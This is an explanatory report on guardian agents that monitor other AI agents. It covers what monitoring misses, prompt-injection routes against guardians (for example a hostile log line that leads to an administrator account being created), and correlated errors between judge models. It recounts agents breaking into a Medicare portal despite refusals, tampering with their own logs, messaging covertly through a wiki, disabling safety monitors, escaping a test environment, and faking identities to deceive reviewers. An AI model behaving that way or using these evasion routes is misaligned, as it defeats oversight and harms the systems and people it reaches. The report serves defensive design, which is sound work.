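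### Four kinds of behaviour that monitoring tends to miss

All these tests start with an action that somebody has already identified as harmful. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, is more concerned about behaviour that does not stand out. He told The Indian Express that current monitoring is especially likely to miss slow persistence, coordination among agents, altered logs, and agents' use of permitted tools for unintended purposes. This is expert opinion, but recent incidents and tests support much of it.

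Slow persistence means making many attempts, each too small to raise an alarm. The agent that the gate refused seven times is a mild example. It tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's key from a backup file, and then openly described this in its final message. Such behaviour was uncommon in that test. The gate refused requests in five of 90 steps, all involving the same product, OpenCode.

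The limits on repeated refusals in Claude Code and Codex are meant to catch this, and they work well against an agent that repeats itself quickly. But an agent that spreads its attempts thinly over a long job could stay below both of Codex's limits. One counts consecutive refusals and resets after any other outcome, and the other covers only the last 50 reviews in a single turn. Claude Code's limit of 20 refusals per session applies however far apart the refusals are.

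Coordination may be visible only to someone watching the whole group. A note that one agent leaves on a shared service looks harmless by itself, even if hundreds of agents are using such notes to divide up an attack. Arora says that none of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face looked suspicious individually. That seems too strong for the attack itself, since stealing credentials is suspicious even when a single agent does it, but it fairly describes the messages that came first.

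Fortune (2026) describes a similar case, in which outside researchers found OpenAI's agents using a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. A guardian assigned to a single agent would have seen it edit a public website, which many agents have good reason to do. Claude Code checks work that one agent formally passes to another, but this check does not cover agents that were never supposed to communicate. Arora adds that if the agents belong to different companies, neither company can see the full exchange.

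Altered logs undermine the guardian's first step. The Indian Express reports that roughly one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their own activity records. The outside investigators' figure of 7% probably measures something different. A guardian should therefore read a log that the working agent cannot change.

Misuse may be hardest to detect when an agent uses permitted tools for unintended ends, because every individual permission is correct. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use of Claude Code, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Coding agents routinely send code to such sites, and this was a leak only because of the content and the destination. Auto mode blocked it, so a guardian can catch this kind of misuse if it has information about which destinations are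 private. Arora also warns that an agent's powers can grow gradually as people add tools, until it does far more than anyone approved.

### The Medicare portal

Arora's example of slow persistence is an incident at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an internal model without all the safeguards used in its public products. The company assigned an agent to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI says its models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

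The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the system. OpenAI and the Australian government say they have found no evidence that it reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said the agent had found a way around blocks telling it "no".

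Nobody noticed the incident until OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will also examine why the government's own systems missed the breach. Even with a complete record and plenty of time, OpenAI's investigation got an important fact wrong at first. The company's email said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month said the model had retrieved some.

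Arora told The Indian Express that monitoring should raise a warning whenever an agent meets a refusal and then tries another route. But agents do this constantly, usually for good reasons, so these warnings would mostly interrupt normal work. When a web page fails to load, for example, the agent looks for another copy. Claude Code and Codex even prompt an agent to look for another way after a refusal, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable one more than half the time.

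A guardian would have to judge whether the agent's new route is consistent with the reason for the refusal. If a website withholds a table, the agent stays within the limit by finding the same figures in a published report, but not by breaking into another website to get them. The guardian also needs to know that the refusal happened. In the Medicare case, the refusals came from other organisations' websites, so a guardian that counted only its own refusals would have missed them.

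### The boundary that a guardian checks against

A guardian can't tell an acceptable route from an unacceptable one without a definition of what the agent is allowed to do. Arora calls the limit of that permission the "delegated-autonomy boundary" and says that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". Many organisations never write this boundary down. Their guardians then check agents against a vague idea of good behaviour, and two reasonable people might disagree about whether an action was a violation.

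In the Medicare case, an instruction to research health spending would have left the agent's limits unclear. Searching government websites for data is part of that task, and a reviewer that checked only whether each action served the task might have approved much of what followed. An instruction to use only data that a website offers to the public would have been much easier to check. The break-in and the earlier attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare plainly violated it.

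The written boundary a guardian needs can be much shorter than an ordinary program's list of forbidden actions. If someone writes that the shop's agent may change the checkout code and nothing else, a language model can work out that deleting an old folder is outside that permission, even though no rule mentions folders.

Claude Code's auto mode, which works roughly this way, trusts only the project the user is working in by default, but a company can add trusted websites, storage and internal services. It comes with more than 20 rules about what to block, and a company can change them. The user's request is also part of the boundary, and Anthropic's finding about misread consent suggests that the reviewer makes most of its mistakes when interpreting that request. Two programmers who know which files matter may both understand "clean up afterwards", but a guardian that has never seen the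 files needs the programmer to name the folder.

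## How a guardian agent adds targets for attack

An attacker can fool a guardian even when it has a complete record and a clear boundary to check against, and fooling it may be more useful to the attacker than fooling the agent it watches. Dev and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, describe this danger in agents that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. An outsider who gains control of such an agent could turn it on targets its owner never chose. A guardian that can suspend other agents or change their settings carries a similar risk.

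### Why attackers would choose the guardian

One of the best precautions against prompt injection is to keep an agent away from untrusted content. The online shop can do this for its bug-fixing agent, but mostly not for a guardian, which has to read suspicious files to do its job.

A guardian agent also tends to have wider access than the agents it watches. Suppose the shop has 50 working agents, each with a credential for one system. A guardian that can read all their records and suspend any of them has some power over all 50 systems. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports that the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warn that whoever takes over an agent inherits its "excessive privileges". According to TechTarget's *News brief*, the agencies also warn in the same guidance of privilege creep,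 in which permissions build up over time. Guardians seem especially prone to this because each new working agent is a reason to widen the guardian's access.

Other systems may act on a guardian's verdicts without further checks. If the shop's software automatically publishes any code that the guardian has marked as safe, an attacker can get malicious code published by tricking the guardian into approving it, without making the guardian run a command. An attacker might also fake signs of a break-in to get the guardian to suspend the payment agent on the shop's busiest day.

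Attackers can also flood a guardian with harmless events that look suspicious. Suppose the shop's staff can investigate 40 alerts a day and an attacker triggers 1,000 false ones. If the staff pick alerts at random, they have about a 4% chance of investigating the real attack. If the guardian itself falls behind, the result depends on its settings. Codex blocks an action when its review times out, so a flood would stop work but would not let the attack through. A guardian that approves whatever it has no time to check would let work continue, but the attack would get through too.

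There is little direct evidence of such floods. Computer Weekly's *Is AI our agent, or are our governments becoming agents for AI?* quotes the closest evidence, from *Agents of Chaos*, a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and other institutions. The researchers observed denial of service, meaning a system became too busy to do its job, and agents that consumed resources without limit. Companies can reduce the risk by capping the alerts any one source can raise, grouping duplicates and holding high-risk actions until somebody reviews them.

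### A hostile line in a log

Suppose the shop adds two security agents. A monitoring agent reads the website's log overnight and reports faults, but cannot change anything. A repair agent acts on the reports and can change almost anything on the server, but it never reads material from outside the company. Each agent looks reasonably safe by itself.

But outsiders can write in the log, because websites often record what visitors type into forms. An attacker submits text that looks like a fault report and recommends creating a new administrator account. The monitoring agent mistakes it for a real fault and includes the recommendation in its report. The repair agent's developers told it to act on these reports, so it creates the account. The attacker now controls the server, and both agents appear to have worked normally in the records.

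The handover hides where the recommendation came from. In the log, it was recognisable as text that a visitor might have written, but in the report it looks like the company's own advice. The monitoring agent may also make the recommendation more convincing by rewriting it, since Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking partly by how the text sounds.

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in real products. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He got Anthropic's agent to hand over secrets because a command that looked safe was approved automatically and its output was published by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," he said. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a job could leave behind material that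 the next stage trusted.

An attack by the security firm Tenet more closely resembles the hostile log. Tenet planted a fake error report in a service that programmers use to track faults, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it tricked coding agents 85% of the time. However, the agent that read the report in that attack could also run commands, whereas the shop's repair agent has another chance to reject the bad advice.

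That extra chance helps less if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each of the shop's two agents is fooled half the time. A single attempt then succeeds one time in four, but an attacker who tries once a night for ten nights has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. (This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures.)

The shop could limit the damage without improving either model. Ordinary software could restrict the monitoring agent's reports to fixed entries, such as the name of the service, the error code and the time. The repair agent could choose from a short list of repairs, such as restarting a service or restoring yesterday's version, and have no permission to create accounts. The hostile line would then cause an unnecessary repair at worst. But any fault that the listed repairs couldn't fix would have to wait for a person.

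### Where an attacker could get in

The log is only one of the places where a guardian gives an attacker something new to aim at.

| Entry point | What an attacker could gain | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Content the guardian inspects | A false verdict, or a command run with the guardian's access | No power to run commands or change systems while reading |
| Memory | A false exception that applies to later checks | Notes that record their source, expire and need approval |
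| Tools and suppliers | Control of every guardian that uses the same component | Approved versions that the guardian cannot replace |
| Messages between agents | Orders that seem to come from a trusted agent | Proof of the sender and a fixed list of permitted requests |
| The guardian's credentials | The guardian's access, without having to fool it again | Narrow credentials that expire quickly and stay out of the model's text |
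| Policy settings | Advance permission for an attack | Settings that the guardian can read but not edit |

Dev and Nath distinguish weaknesses that every language model has from those that appear only when developers add memory, tools or communication with other agents. A company can avoid some of the second kind by leaving out some of those parts. They also argue that most existing safeguards suit chatbots, which converse with a supervising person and produce only text. An agent that reads hostile material and acts on it for hours does more than produce text, and it does so without a person supervising each step.

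Planted memories are dangerous because they resemble useful ones. For example, a guardian should remember that a certain backup program often triggers false alarms. If an attacker plants a similar note about a harmful program, the guardian may ignore that program in every agent it watches. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a proposed industry standard for protecting agents, warns that injected instructions can also spread from one agent to another and persist across tasks.

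A company can't remove the risk from tools and suppliers just by configuring its own guardian carefully. PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) reports that Island Technology found thousands of malicious code collections disguised as add-ons for agents, which an agent might download on its own. Software from trusted suppliers can also have flaws. A researcher at GMO Flatt Security found one in the software Anthropic provides for running Claude Code on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It could have let an attacker compromise any project that used the software, including Anthropic's own. The flaw no longer poses the same danger, but attackers had already exploited related mistakes in how people set the software up.

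Agents can send one another misleading messages without an outside attacker. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute of Anthropic and OpenAI models that had internet access and weakened safeguards. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent created several fake identities to win approval for malicious code, and tried to persuade people or their AI coding tools to run it. The institute had deliberately made the conditions permissive, and it found no evidence of real harm. Still, an agent willing to deceive a human reviewer might well try to deceive a guardian too.

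*Agents of Chaos* also found that agents could impersonate others and that unsafe practices spread between them. A digital signature, which proves which program sent a message and that nobody altered it, would prevent much of the impersonation. But it would not have protected the shop from the hostile log, because the monitoring agent really did send the report and its signature would have been valid. The repair agent also needs a limit on what the monitoring agent may ask it to do.

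Attacks on credentials and settings can keep doing harm after an agent is fooled. In the tests of planted files reported by Help Net Security, researchers took over a Claude Code user's account with a stolen login token, without running any code. The file aimed at Codex changed settings for the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command in any project. A similar change to a guardian's settings could switch off a check for every agent in the company. OpenAI's agents disabled safety monitors in October, so a company also has to protect these settings from the agents being monitored.

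### AI Now's case against agents in cyber defence

In *Friendly Fire*, released by the AI Now Institute on 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf reported that Claude Code and Codex could be turned against their users when asked to review untrusted code. Both agents were running in modes that let a model approve commands automatically. Milanov and Khlaaf argued that such weaknesses should keep agents out of cyber defence altogether.

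Milanov and Khlaaf infer from this that the flaw lies in the design of language models, which cannot reliably distinguish the text they read from the instructions they should follow. Filters and training catch familiar patterns, but an attacker can phrase the same harmful request in countless other ways, so a better model will not remove the flaw. Restricting the agent removes much of the automation that makes it useful, and they do not expect tired human reviewers to catch the attacks that filters and training miss. The AI Now Institute therefore advises organisations not to use agents "in sensitive contexts such as cyber defense, national security, and critical infrastructure".

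The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, a more technical account of the same work, gives narrower advice to organisations whose failures could endanger people. It recommends keeping an agent away from untrusted content if any of the following is true:

- The agent can run arbitrary code.
- It can reach sensitive systems, including the computer it runs on.
- Its output passes into an automated process that does not clean the data first.
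- Its output informs decisions about security or safety.

The first three conditions allow a carefully restricted guardian, but the last rules out almost any guardian, because a guardian's purpose is to inform security decisions.

AI Now's argument also relied on doubts about the threat. Milanov and Khlaaf called AI companies' claims about their models' ability to carry out attacks unsubstantiated, and concluded that defensive agents added risk without a proven need. Three days after they published, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. That attack makes this part of the argument much weaker than it was on 8 July, though it does not show how common such attacks will be.

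### Is the model's design to blame?

The inference has good support. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote their attack for one Anthropic model, and it worked unchanged on two newer Anthropic models and one OpenAI model. In some runs the newer models detected a mismatch but continued. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reached the same view of prompt injection by a different route. The experiment's main weakness is that it does not show how reliable the attack was, because the researchers report repeated success but no success rate.

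A flaw that nobody can remove may still become less common. In the public competition described earlier, attacks succeeded far less often against the most resistant model than against the least resistant. The Hacker News notes that Claude Code had also stopped a cruder attack that a programmer hid in his own code. This improvement helps more against careless attackers than against a patient one who can keep trying.

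Meged instead attributes the vulnerabilities he found to how the surrounding software decided what to trust. In his tests, prompt injection only delivered the attack. Google's product, for example, let its agent act without enforcing a restriction the user had set. This is an ordinary software fault that developers can correct whatever the model's design.

His experience with Anthropic is less encouraging. The company closed every hole he reported, but he learned from each repair where to look next and kept finding new ways to extract secrets. Most plausibly, the model's design makes these attacks possible, and the software around it largely determines how much harm they do. AI Now is probably right that no model update will end the problem, but to justify a ban, it also has to show that the surrounding software can't contain the damage.

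In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli, who works on tracing the origin of AI content at Polygraf AI, accepts AI Now's account of the model's weakness but rejects its conclusion about defence. He blames a common arrangement in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and can reach sensitive systems, with only a classifier to stop it. If a company separates those powers, an attacker can do much less with a successful injection. The Hacker News points out that AI Now's test had no sandbox between the agent and the computer, so the result does not show how well isolation would have worked.

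AI Now answers that an attacker who can run code inside a sandbox can look for a way out. Researchers disclosed two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox in 2026. Milanov and Khlaaf did not attempt an escape, but later that month OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent of one another, so that one failure does not defeat them all. This is a reason not to rely on any single sandbox, but sandboxes are still useful because an attacker must find a second flaw to escape and may be noticed while looking.

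Neelou and colleagues consider separation robust in theory but impractical for many companies, which would have to rebuild their applications. They propose a method that is easier to adopt, which marks untrusted text with special labels and relies partly on the model to respect them. But AI Now says models lack this ability, and the evidence on how models treat labels suggests that the method would not be enough alone.

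AI Now's strongest answer may be its condition about decisions. A sandbox protects the computer but doesn't make the guardian's verdict correct. If hostile text leads an isolated guardian to judge a harmful program safe, and the shop installs the program, the attack succeeds without any escape from the sandbox.

### What carries over to guardians of other agents

Milanov and Khlaaf tested agents that review code. The guardians most like these agents are the ones that investigate, for example by opening a file a working agent downloaded or running a suspicious program to see what it does. Such a guardian handles the same kind of hostile material with similar powers, so the finding applies to it almost directly.

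A guardian that only approves or refuses commands is less exposed to attack. Claude Code's reviewer, for example, does not see the web pages and files that the working agent has read, and it has no tools that an attacker could misuse. Such a guardian can still give a wrong verdict. In AI Now's experiment, the automatic approval modes, which are a simple kind of guardian, did not stop the harmful command, though nothing suggests that anyone took control of the approving model. The Hacker News considered the finding limited because users had to switch these modes on, but Anthropic has since made its version the default.

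The researchers did not plant memories, alter a guardian's policy or try to take over an agent with authority over others, so the experiment provides little evidence about those entry points in the table. Tenet's fake error report and Meged's work on handovers are more relevant to the hostile log. None of these tests followed an attack all the way from a monitoring agent to a repair agent, so the scenario remains a plausible combination of weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated separately.

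### The developers' response and the policy dispute

Milanov and Khlaaf told both developers about the attack, although neither company's disclosure policy covers this type of problem. The researchers knew of no update that would fix the problem, and The Hacker News reported no real-world attacks using their method.

OpenAI still recommends agents for defence. SC Media's *Hastily deployed agentic security is not the answer to enterprise cyber threats*, a column from the security company SimSpace, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying, "Give your security team an agent." The column objects that untested agents with access to live code and infrastructure settings can create new vulnerabilities. The objection is reasonable, although SimSpace sells environments for testing such agents.

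OpenAI's full advice is more cautious than that slogan. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. OpenAI tells other organisations to start with read-only scans and alert reviews, and to allow limited automatic actions only later. In the shop, read-only access would have stopped the repair agent from creating the attacker's account, but the monitoring agent could still have written a false report that a hurried employee might have followed.

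Other policy researchers want governments to use more AI in defence. Two days before AI Now's release, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) urged the European Union in *When AI Agents Attack* to invest in AI defences and monitor threats in real time. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Gregory Allen, a former American defence official, who thinks the military should protect its systems with advanced AI but recognises that this adds a new category of risk. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, wants wider access to such tools because he expects that Chinese models will soon be able to attack American organisations on their own.

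These arguments show that refusing to use agents has drawbacks, but they do not show that the agents are safe. After its break-in, Hugging Face used agents to analyze the attack log, which it estimates saved days. Read literally, AI Now's fourth condition would have ruled this out. An agent doing this work can read a copy of the log on a separate machine without live credentials, and staff can check its main findings before they act. The remaining danger is that the analysis is misleading, which could also happen if a tired person read the log.

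The security experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) believe that established security practices and policy choices can largely control the risks of language models. For ordinary companies, the evidence supports that view better than it supports a complete ban, if they meet the first three of AI Now's conditions. Whether they also need to meet the fourth should depend on how much harm a wrong verdict could do.

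The five countries' joint guidance to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency is a sensible way to apply this. The shop can restore yesterday's website if a guardian makes a mistake, but a power company cannot undo a blackout. AI Now's stricter advice is therefore much more persuasive for power companies, at least for any agent whose verdict could change how the grid runs. American operators do not seem to be waiting for better safeguards. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in December that AI was becoming integral to the country's critical infrastructure faster than anyone could protect against the risks.

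## Why two models can make the same mistake

A second guardian can catch harmful actions that the first one misses. If the online shop's guardian misses one harmful action in 20, another of the same quality should catch nearly all of those, provided the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. Chris Hughes, an executive at the agent security company Zenity, warns in SC Media's *How humans will help manage the emergence of Guardian Agents* that guardians may inherit the weaknesses they are meant to guard against, and suggests that they may need separate models. How much a separate model adds depends on whether it misses the same actions as the first.

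### How correlation changes the arithmetic

Suppose two guards check every action. They could be guardian agents or ordinary programs. Either can stop an action, so a harmful one gets through only if both miss it. Each guard misses a fraction p of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair misses p² of harmful actions. With p at 5%, that is 0.25%, or one in 400.

If the guards fail on the same actions more often than chance would predict, their mistakes are correlated. The correlation, r, is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when the guards always fail together. The formula then becomes:

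joint miss rate = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Suppose two guards each miss a share p of harmful actions, and r is the correlation between their misses. If their misses were unrelated, both guards would miss the same action p² of the time. If they always failed together, that share would be p, which is p(1 − p) higher. The correlation sets how much of this extra overlap occurs, so the pair misses p² + rp(1 − p) of harmful actions. With p at 5% and r at 0.5, the pair misses 0.25% plus half of 4.75%, or about 2.6%, which is about ten times the rate for unrelated guards. Once one guard has missed an action, the chance that the other misses it too is about 53% instead of 5%.

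| Correlation (r) | Both miss, if each guard misses 5% | Both miss, if each guard misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |

With a correlation of only 0.1, two guards that each miss 5% let through about three times as much as multiplying their miss rates would predict. Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the guards. Cutting each guard's miss rate from 5% to 1% makes an uncorrelated pair 25 times safer, but a pair with a correlation of 0.5 only about five times safer.

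*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives a version of the formula for guards with different miss rates. It also points out that a correlated guard still helps if it stops anything the other lets through. At r = 0.5, adding the second guard cuts the miss rate from 5% to 2.6%. It also adds false alarms, because either guard can stop a harmless action. Two uncorrelated guards, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would together stop about 2% of harmless actions.

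### The 1986 experiment on independent programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. Some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and taking the majority's answer. Duplicating hardware works well because parts wear out at different times, but it was unclear whether separate teams would make different design mistakes. Builders of critical systems already relied on the idea. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if two programs disagreed.

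Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same written specification for a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

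Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, more than one program failed. Given the programs' individual failure rates, there would have been about 127 such tests if the mistakes were unrelated. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Several students made the same subtle errors. The program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true when the computer rounds its numbers. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make mistakes in the same parts of a problem because those parts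 are harder. About half of the faults they found appeared in two or more programs, perhaps because testing had already removed the more obvious faults.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also had several faults in common with the others. Supporters of the method objected so strongly that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that such systems might be less reliable than the multiplication suggests, not that multiple versions were useless. Later work supports this view. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton showed that several versions could still give useful gains without being independent.

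Independence is even harder to prove when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. A joint failure expected once in a billion runs will not show up in any test a company can afford.

### How often language models share mistakes

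Language models have more in common than 27 students do, because developers train them in similar ways on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

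These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They cannot be used as r in the formula, because r concerns how often both models are wrong on the same case. But they do show that models from different companies are often wrong for what look like similar reasons. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same basic design, and also between accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

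*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It also found that models judging other models' answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

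If this carries over to agents, a guardian built on the same model as the working agent could accept that agent's decisions too readily. Codex is an obvious place to look for the effect because it uses one Codex agent to review another. However, Goel and colleagues did not test agents, and they showed that similarity and high marks are correlated but did not prove that one causes the other.

Newer work has measured how much evidence a panel of judges provides. If n judges have an average correlation of r, a standard formula treats them as worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than three. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges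 were worth about 3.5.

Such a panel is only sometimes worthwhile. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members alone. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel drawn from seven model families did not meaningfully beat its best member on tests of language understanding and preference. A company may therefore do about as well with one model as with nine, if it can find out which is best.

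### Do the results apply to security?

None of those tasks required a model to decide whether an agent's action was dangerous. Multiple-choice questions have one agreed answer, while a security judgment depends on what the user allowed and what the action would do. The most relevant measurement comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested several recent language models and a set of 174 fixed rules on 1,119 proposed agent actions. The correct response to 560 of the actions was to block them.

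Two of the judges, both Anthropic models, each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have missed the same 1.1%. They both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. When Yang paired one of these models with the fixed rules, which missed 13.4% alone, the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from unrelated mistakes. Yang cautions that the test detected no correlation between rules and models but did not prove that there is none.

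The difference was just as large when Yang added guards to a bigger group. Three Anthropic models together let through 32 of the 560 actions, if a request for human review counts as a miss. Adding an OpenAI model caught 13 of those 32, and adding the rules caught 28. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shared mistakes with the other models about as much as the Anthropic models did with each other.

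This is good evidence that the general findings carry over to security judgements, at least for models that read the same description of an action. But it is one study by one author, and the rules and the main test cases came from the same project. On a set of risky commands collected by another team, where every guard missed most cases, the rules and models shared many more mistakes, and the pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat the guards, so the joint miss rates may be a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would get past them.

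### Where the shared mistakes come from

The most direct cause is a shared base model, which developers can adapt into several products. Kim and colleagues compared two Llama models, one of which was the other with vision added, and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A buyer may not be able to detect such a link. In the same data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

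Training is another likely cause. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* describes two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Separate companies also train on overlapping text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models made in forecasting 568 events. It suggests this is because the developers all use large parts of the public internet, tune their models on human feedback and build them in broadly similar ways, but it did not test these explanations separately.

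Using one supplier adds a practical risk, because the supplier can change several guards at once or change one without the customer noticing. While Yang was collecting judgments from Anthropic's Opus model, an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign of the switch was the field that records which model replied. If the shop chooses two models because they make different mistakes, it should record which versions actually answer, or it may end up using a pair it never tested.

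Even unrelated models can make the same mistake if they share context or instructions. If neither guardian can see what is in an old folder, neither can detect that it holds the only copy of a password. If both are told to "clean up afterwards", both may interpret the instruction too broadly. Researchers likewise traced many shared faults in conventional software to gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Giving the second guardian different information, such as the folder's contents, could therefore help more than giving it a different model. However, this also exposes the guardian to more text that an attacker could have written.

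Finally, two models can make the same mistake because the case itself is difficult. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the extra shared misses, depending on how one measures difficulty and what counts as a miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed attributed 71% of the association among most of their safeguards to difficulty. If an action looks harmless to any reasonable reader, a company cannot fix the problem by switching to a different model.

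### Choosing a second guard

The shop has three realistic choices for its second guard: a capable model from another family, a weaker and simpler model, or a check that uses no AI. The table shows what each could add to a guard that misses 5%. The correlations for the two capable models come from *SynthAVE*, which measured 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families on product labels. The 53% miss rate for the rules comes from Yang's least familiar cases. The other values are assumptions.

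| Second guard | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, same family | 5% | 0.53 | 2.8% |
| Capable model, different family | 5% | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Weak model, unrelated mistakes | 30% | 0 | 1.5% |
| Weak model, partly shared mistakes | 30% | 0.2 | 3.5% |
| Fixed rules on unfamiliar actions | 53% | 0 | 2.6% |

Using a model from a different family seems to help modestly, but this is not guaranteed. Yang found no clear advantage from mixing suppliers once the comparison used models with recorded versions. The OpenAI model had at first seemed less correlated with the others, partly because its output often referred the case to a human instead of giving a decision. Such a referral counts as catching a mistake only if someone is available to review it.

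Supplier names are a poor guide to how much two models differ, and comparing the models' writing may be a better one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a file compressor to compare the writing of 38 models. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the saving shows how alike two models are without any access to their workings. The researchers then checked the models' mistakes on ten separate families of tests. The roughly one-fifth of pairs whose writing was least alike shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the pairs whose writing was most alike. The link was fairly weak after accounting for the models' ability and the meaning of what they wrote, and the study tested no agents or security tasks. For now, a company could use the method to decide which pairs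 to test.

The table also shows that if a weaker guard missed 30% of harmful actions, but its misses were unrelated to the existing guard's, it would add more protection than a related model as capable as the existing guard. The misses would probably be correlated, though, because actions that get past a strong model will often get past a weak one too. With these miss rates, a correlation of only 0.35 would mean that the weak guard caught nothing the strong one missed.

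A guard that is much weaker than the agent may also fail to understand what it sees. Suppose the shop's agent rewrites the checkout page so that it secretly sends card numbers elsewhere. A small model that cannot follow the code must rely mostly on the agent's description of it, and the agent may be wrong or hijacked. The survey *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) reports that less capable models write poor critiques and that critique alone does not guarantee safety. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge cannot recognise a right answer to a question that it gets wrong. A weak guard would therefore also tend to raise false alarms about sound work that it does not understand.

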